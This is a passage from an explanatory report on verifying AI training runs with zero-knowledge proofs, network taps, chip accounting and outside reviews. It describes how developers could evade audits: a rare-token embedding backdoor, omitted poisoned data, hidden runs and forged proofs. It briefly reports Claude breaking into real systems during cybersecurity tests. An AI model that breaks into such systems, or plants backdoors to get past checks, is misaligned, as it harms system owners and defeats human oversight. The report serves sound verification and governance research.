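Their test also left out tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs split a single matrix multiplication and add up their partial results. Developers often use it within a machine to train very large models. The two deterministic settings that worked for these additions reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% and 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that the faster setting could make each step take 6–10% longer, though some of this time might overlap with other work. They propose writing custom software to avoid the slowdown, and haven't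 tested the effect on a full training run.

These slowdowns are still tiny compared with Open-1B's, because this plan needs repeatable results only on the developer's own kind of chip. The prover must instead account for the differences between chips. Each kind of GPU adds and rounds numbers in its own way, so engineers currently have to write a separate set of equations for each.

### Watching the network

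Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two ways to record the traffic. The auditor can install a network tap, which copies the signals in a cable without changing them, or the developer can use programmable network cards that sign a record of what they carried. The cards would be easier to add to existing clusters, but the auditor would have to trust their maker and firmware. The long-term plan is to use taps everywhere.

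A tap has to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. SHA-256 is fast enough in hardware, but opening a Merkle tree built with it takes about 150,000 equations, compared with about 1,500 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The plan therefore uses SHA-256 for the traffic and Poseidon for the values inside the GPUs. The zkVM checks that each chosen number that crossed the network appears in both records.

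That number is hard to find in the traffic because Nvidia's communication software splits data into packets differently depending on its settings, and many messages contain partial sums rather than finished values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a modified version of the software with a fixed layout, or an official mode from Nvidia. They consider this one of the three most critical problems in the plan, along with deterministic attention and proving the backward pass.

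Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, explains how rivals could use a tap that only one of them trusts. The tap would send out nothing but hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres would give the developer a copy of everything leaving the tap, so the developer could recompute the hashes and check that no secrets were escaping. Both sides could inspect the splitter under a microscope, which is far easier than inspecting a chip.

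Cankaya is more cautious about training than about serving finished models. When a model answers users, a tap can monitor the relatively small amount of text passing in and out of a group of a few hundred chips. In training, those chips also exchange huge amounts of data with the rest of the cluster. The auditor would have to treat the whole cluster as one monitored unit, or tap very fast internal links and probably record only random samples of their traffic. Baker and colleagues also say that work remains on designing suitable taps and on establishing from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

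A tap between machines cannot capture the traffic inside a machine. Each machine typically contains eight GPUs, which exchange data in every layer when tensor parallelism is used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that protected GPUs could sign hashes of this traffic, but this would again require trusting the chip's maker. They add that current GPUs lack the necessary interface and speed.

### What the sample can miss

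With 4,605 random checks, the chance of finding a false entry depends on how common false entries are:

| Share of false entries | Chance of finding one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.5% | 3 million |

One in a million of Llama 3.1 405B's weights is still 405,000 weights, and a developer could change the model's behavior by altering fewer. The model has a table with one row of 16,384 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens. By rewriting the row for one rare token, the developer could change how the model processes that token without affecting text that doesn't contain it, which would suit a backdoor. This alters about eight in a million of the table's entries, so 4,605 checks of the table would have a 3.5% chance of finding it.

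Poisoned documents are similarly rare. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment made up 1.6 of every million training tokens. If the developer trained on them but left them out of the committed dataset, every later calculation would still follow correctly from the text used. To catch the omission, the auditor would have to pick one of the undeclared tokens and find that it wasn't in the dataset. This check needs a few thousand equations instead of 1.5 million, so an auditor who worries mainly about hidden data could run it millions of times.

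The table also assumes that the auditor has picked the right step and the right operation. In their formal analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check 1,000 steps. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.004%. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the chance of checking it is 1%. Single-operation checks, which take less compute, cover even less. A step contains more than 2,600 large matrix products, so if only one product in that run is false, 10,000 of these checks have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects large-scale cheating and doesn't guarantee that every step is correct.

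Faulty chips in large clusters also occasionally produce wrong numbers without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A developer caught with one false value could blame the hardware. Cankaya points out that this weakens deterrence, but that an agreement would also collapse if auditors treated every technical error as cheating. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

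### Limits on computation are easier to check

The plan works much better for a rule that limits the total amount of computation. A developer who wants to hide a lot of computation has to make the model bigger, use more data or train for more steps, and each leaves evidence throughout the run:

- If the model is wider than declared, its weight matrices have the wrong shape, and the first check of the weights fails.
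- If the model has extra layers, its gradients and network traffic don't match the declared design.
- If the developer used ten times the declared data, about 90% of the input checks fail, so two checks have a 99% chance of revealing it. For twice the data, the auditor needs seven checks, and for 10% more, 49.
- If training took more steps than declared, the tap records more rounds of communication than the developer's chain has entries.

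Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost only $15,000–25,000. The developer can also commit to a limit on computation before training. Each proof would then include a running total and fail if that total exceeded the limit.

This seems the most promising use of the plan, but it has a loophole. The opening proof shows that the developer performed one correct step from the committed weights, but not that those weights were random. A developer could train a model in secret, declare the result as its starting point, and then carry out an honest run below the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proofs of where the starting weights came from to a future version. Even with such proofs, an auditor would have to look for undisclosed runs.

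### What nobody has built yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation the riskiest. They write in their summary that nobody has demonstrated one for a network with a million or more parameters.

Taken literally, this is wrong, because Sun et al., Kaizen and VeriLoRA all proved backward passes through networks with at least 10 million weights.

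The detailed description of the problem is narrower and makes more sense. The proof must cover a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, with gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. The earlier systems all proved integer or fixed-point versions. A first success with a million parameters would show that the method works, but Llama 3.1 405B is 405,000 times larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if researchers found a fundamental obstacle.

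The basic plan also leaves out much of how developers build current models. Many frontier models are sparse, meaning that a small part of the model, the router, selects which other parts process each token. The recipe can't list these choices in advance, so the developer would have to commit to them at every step and prove that the router made them correctly. FlashProve shows that a prover can handle a finished sparse model, but training one also involves much less predictable network traffic and extra loss terms that keep the parts evenly used.

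Reinforcement learning is even harder to prove because the model generates its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer commit to the random seeds, then prove that the model at that point in training would have produced the replies it was trained on. The developer would also have to prove that each reward was computed correctly. If a second neural network assigns the rewards, that network needs a training proof of its own. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a simple program can check the answers.

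Some frontier developers also train a single model across several data centres. The auditor might then have to combine records from sites connected by network links that different companies control.

### Can faster provers close the gap?

Researchers are making provers faster, but they rarely test their hardware on AI. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, with reported speedups of up to more than a thousand times over an ordinary processor. Only three teams tested a neural network, and all three used image networks much smaller than today's language models.

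The Chimera system made sumcheck about eight times faster on a GPU, but complete proofs became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because the commitments then took most of the time. TensorZKP, presented in 2026, looks more useful because it speeds up several parts of the proving process. It uses tensor cores and is reportedly 36 times as fast as an ordinary GPU prover.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to cut the 90 equations per multiplication to between 30 and 50. They also think a mathematical shortcut for floating-point products could reduce the largest part of the computation by a factor of 10 to 100. If the best of these gains could all be combined with TensorZKP's, the computation needed to prove each token would fall by a factor of about 11,000, from roughly a million times the training computation to about 100 times. That is very optimistic, since TensorZKP speeds up a different type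 of proof system and the gains may not multiply. Even then, proving the whole run would take far more computation than the training itself, although a developer could prove a much larger sample of it.

The initial assumptions are also uncertain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each GPU can process a million equations per second, which they say may be optimistic, and each multiplication might need 50 to 150 equations.

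A specialised chip could help, but cryptographers have changed their preferred proof systems, commitments and number sizes within a few years. Xia and colleagues warn that a chip built for one generation of these methods could be obsolete before it ships. They favour programmable designs and reusing AI chips. One team has already run two of the main proof operations on Google's TPUs, which matched a GPU on one and beat it on the other.

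In November 2026, Xia and colleagues cited the June paper as a research agenda. They gave its title as *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, which is apparently a revised and more modest version. They support the paper's central idea of committing during training and proving later, and expect it to become practical in the medium term. But they know of no published design in which network equipment commits to a model's values as they pass through it.

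The closest working system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention is the one in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, which also commits to intermediate values. It slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. These figures cover more than hashing, but they suggest that the researchers' 0.5–1.5% allowance for commitments may be too low.

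Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they improve. The main plan is to repeat random parts of the recorded work in a sealed room inside the developer's data centre, on separate computers that the developer, the auditor and a third party each trust. The computers would release a result only if they all agreed. Both plans use the same commitments, so an auditor could begin with the sealed room and switch to proofs later. If the developer kept the underlying data, the auditor could also ask for proofs of old training runs once provers were fast enough.

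## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

A valid proof can show outsiders that a developer performed a training run exactly as described, but it covers only the run the developer chose to prove. Even a fast, mathematically sound prover that needed little computation would have this limit.

### At least this much, or at most this much

A proof of a training run shows that the developer did at least that much computation, which is what a customer who paid for the run wants to know. Enforcing a limit on computation requires assurance that the developer did no more than the limit allows, on the chips used for the run or any others. Further proofs of the same kind can't provide this assurance by themselves, because each one only raises the known minimum.

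An inspector who knows how many chips the developer has can get an upper limit by subtraction:

possible hidden computation = what the chips could have done − what the developer proves they did

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s, and an inspector wants to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, over 90 days. Chips reach only part of their advertised speed in practice. At 40% of that speed, the cluster could have done about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer proves a declared run of 1.5 × 10^25 and another 1.0 × 10^25 of work for customers, only 0.6 × 10^25 is left, too little for the hidden run. But if the developer's engineers can reach 50%, the total is about 3.9 × 10^25, which leaves 1.4 × 10^25, enough for the hidden run. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate the best speed a job can reach on a given cluster.

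The subtraction also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate its harmless work. The forged logs in earlier sections let a thief or a lazy worker claim training they hadn't done. Under a limit on computation, a developer could use the same forgeries to free up chip time for a secret run.

### Accounting for the chips

Shavit tries to show that a forbidden run didn't happen, partly by establishing which runs did. The design works like this:

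1. Firmware on each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the data, settings and checkpoints.
3. An inspector examines a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer has to supply a matching transcript, and the two sides check that retraining from it would have produced that snapshot, using a method similar to proof-of-learning.
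4. The countries that make the chips track who owns them, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The developer no longer decides which runs to prove, because it must provide a transcript for every snapshot in the sample. A snapshot without a transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. The inspector also has to confirm that no other valid transcript could have led to the same snapshot. Otherwise, the developer could hide a forbidden run by submitting a transcript of a permitted one.

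Untracked chips limit what this can detect. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. At 40% of peak speed, as in the example above, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,300 untracked H100s, and a run of 10^26 would take about 33,000.

These numbers are more worrying if frontier models take less computation than people assumed. After Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argued that this was bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. Another user fairly replied that the strongest models could still have taken more, because Anthropic said only "most". But a secret run can break a rule without producing the world's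 strongest model.

Shavit's design also does not cover what happens after training. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run them on consumer chips.

### Where training proofs fit among other checks

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an agreement into four tasks. Proofs of declared work help with some more than others:

| What the inspector has to establish | How much a proof of declared work helps |
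|---|---|
| The developer produced its declared models and outputs as it said | Directly |
| The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Directly, if a program can measure the property |
| The known data centres did nothing else | Only together with an estimate of everything they did |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips | Not at all |

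They then describe six layers of checks: security features inside chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They place proof-of-learning in the sensor layer. Physically secured computers would repeat parts of the declared work to check that the developer had described it accurately. Power meters and other sensors would give an estimate of the data centre's total computation, and the declared work would have to add up to that estimate.

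Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built, and several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. The three human layers are the closest to ready, but how effective they would be is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or how good at lying they are. However, a whistleblower can reveal an unrecorded data centre, which no proof about a declared run can do.

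Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on all its chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of its computing power went to improving its models, serving customers and other uses. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen argue that a company with strong reasons to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

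For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. So the method suits a rule about how a company divides its computing power, but it is too coarse to exclude a single large run.

### Models that nobody mentions

A developer can prove things about one model without disclosing a stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some models that the company hadn't released. One of them, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders would have learned nothing about Model 2 from a valid proof of Mythos 5's score; they know about it because Anthropic chose to report it.

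Commitments don't prove that a developer has disclosed every model it trained. A developer that has published commitments to five models may still have trained a sixth. An auditor could require a signed declaration that the list is complete. There is no mathematical way to verify that declaration, but a developer can be punished by law for making a false one.

Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose their use of computing power through a channel that penalises false reports, starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Companies would also state explicitly that they aren't using outside computing power to get around the count. Executives who might be liable for a false statement would have a reason to investigate their own companies. That wouldn't help if the executives were willing to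 lie, or if their staff were hiding something from them.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof covers only what its specification states, and the specification can contain mistakes. In spring 2026, Google's quantum researchers wanted to show they had found an efficient quantum circuit for part of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the circuit. They wrote a program that simulates a circuit, tests it on 9,024 random inputs and counts the resources it uses, then ran it in a zkVM to get a proof.

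Two weeks later, a security company produced a proof that passed Google's verifier and reported better figures on every measure, as Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes:

| Resource | Google's two circuits | Trail of Bits' circuit, as reported in its proof |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17 million each | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 and 1,175 | 1,164 |
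| Toffoli gates (an especially costly operation) | 2.1 million and 2.7 million | 0 |

The circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. Google's program didn't check that each operation had a valid type code, and certain invalid codes made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as input and output, which let the circuit reset qubits to zero and break the rule that quantum operations must be reversible. Trail of Bits exploited these bugs without breaking the cryptography or making a discovery in quantum computing. The zkVM correctly proved that the faulty program had run. Google has since fixed the program, and the bugs don't affect Google's scientific claims.

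A proof of training computation would also depend on a program that counts operations correctly. Trail of Bits suggests that Google left out some safety checks because each one adds to an already long proving time. Developers of training proofs would be under even more pressure to save time. The forged proof was also cryptographically indistinguishable from an honest one, so after someone finds a bug like this, nobody can rely on earlier proofs from the same program. A developer would have to prove its old training runs again, which it could do only if it had kept the records.

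A circuit can also leave out an equation. Consider a simplified ReLU circuit in which, as in zkDL, the prover supplies a size m and a sign bit b for each input x. The circuit checks two equations:

- x = m × (2b − 1)
- output = m × b

If x is 6, an honest prover supplies m = 6 and b = 1, and the output is 6. The circuit also needs the equation b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only when b is 0 or 1. Without it, a dishonest prover could supply m = 2 and b = 2. The first equation still holds, because 2 × 3 = 6, but the output is 4.

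A developer who tests only honest proofs won't notice that the equation is missing, because those proofs pass with or without it. The reworked version of zkLLM that accepted changed weights had a gap of this general kind.

FlashProve used formal verification, which can close some of these gaps, but people still have to decide whether the proved theorem establishes what a regulator needs to know. If someone tampers with the training data before the developer commits to it, a proof will also cover the tampered data without revealing the tampering.

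### What the recipe doesn't reveal

Even a complete and accurate account of a training run does not establish what the model can do. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in two years. A developer could then prove that it had obeyed a limit of 10^25 FLOP while producing a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

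A limit based on pretraining loss would account for better pretraining methods, since it measures the result instead of the effort. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which trains the model to do things like solve science problems and write code. A developer could prove that its model was within the loss limit, then use reinforcement learning to make it much more capable.

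Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule addresses the danger. Verified test results give more direct evidence of a model's ability, but a weak attempt at a test can make the model look less capable than it is.

### What a reviewer with access can find

The main alternative today is a reviewer who sees confidential material and publishes a judgement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

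People who read examples left out of the public version thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A cryptographic proof couldn't have produced that finding, because someone had to read the examples and judge what they meant.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they would have had little chance of noticing if it gave the wrong score for a model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions.

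METR has had more access in other reviews. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, it received answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review. Its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

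Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude broke into real systems, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A valid proof that the first scan processed all its transcripts correctly would not have revealed the fourth incident, because the scan didn't include the transcripts that contained it.

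| Problem | Would a valid proof reveal it? | Would a trusted reviewer find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reported a score that the committed model didn't earn | Yes | Probably only by running the test again |
| One step of a declared run was false | Yes, if the proof covers every step | Very unlikely |
| The developer served customers a different model from the one it tested | Yes, if it has to prove its replies | Perhaps, with access to its servers |
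| The developer has a stronger model that it hasn't declared | No | Perhaps, from documents or staff |
| A safety check left out some of the evidence | No | Perhaps |
| The evidence doesn't support the developer's conclusion | No | Yes, if the reviewer is competent and sees enough |

Anyone can check a published proof, whereas readers of a review have to trust the reviewer's skill and independence. But many of the claims that matter most can't be written as equations. For example, no circuit can compute the claim in Anthropic's Risk Report that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or refuted. Cotra also warns that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

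The two methods would work well together. A reviewer could check that the list of models is plausible and the specification is sensible, and proofs could remove the need to take the numbers on trust.

### Building proofs before a rule requires them

The best-known laws, the EU AI Act and SB 53, don't seem to require cryptographic proofs like the ones described here. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, which includes the computation used in training, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A less prominent standard or a contract might require such proofs.

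No frontier developer seems to publish proofs of its own training runs. FlashProve comes closest, but it proves a finished model's replies, not its training, and Anthropic didn't test it on Claude. Anthropic publishes its own measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. It plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

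One reason to build these systems early is that governments are more likely to agree on rules they can check. Baker and colleagues argue that investment, pilot projects and attempts to break the designs will determine whether states have tested tools when they need them. Google's experience supports this, since outsiders found serious bugs within two weeks of publication, and it is better to find them before a treaty depends on the program. Timing also matters for each training run, because a developer can produce a proof years later but can't go back and make the commitments that should have fixed the record during training.

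There are also good reasons to wait. A future rule might limit loss, test results or the share of computing power spent on research, and an expensive system for proving training computation would be little help with any of these. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing while the science of measuring the risk is so immature. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. A proof of a narrow claim might also make the public too confident about what it doesn't cover.

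These objections apply mostly to expensive provers and new hardware. They are much weaker against publishing commitments to models and datasets, keeping records that make later proofs possible, and running small public trials that outsiders can attack. Developers could reasonably start on these three steps now and wait for clearer rules before paying to prove large parts of a training run.
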